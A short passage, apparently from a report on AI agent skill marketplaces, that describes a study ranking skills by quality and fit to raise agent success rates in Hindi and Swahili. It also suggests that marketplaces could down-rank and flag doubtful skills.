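Checking quality can also make a small supply of skills more useful. Liu and colleagues built a system that ranks skills by quality and how well they fit a task, without removing any from the catalogue. In tests with tools such as calendars and smart-home devices, choosing skills this way raised agents' success rate by 12.9 percentage points in Hindi and 5.6 in Swahili. The test pools included machine-translated and model-written skills, so the result doesn't show how a real Hindi marketplace would perform. A marketplace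 could likewise rank doubtful skills lower and attach a warning, blocking only those with clear evidence of serious harm.
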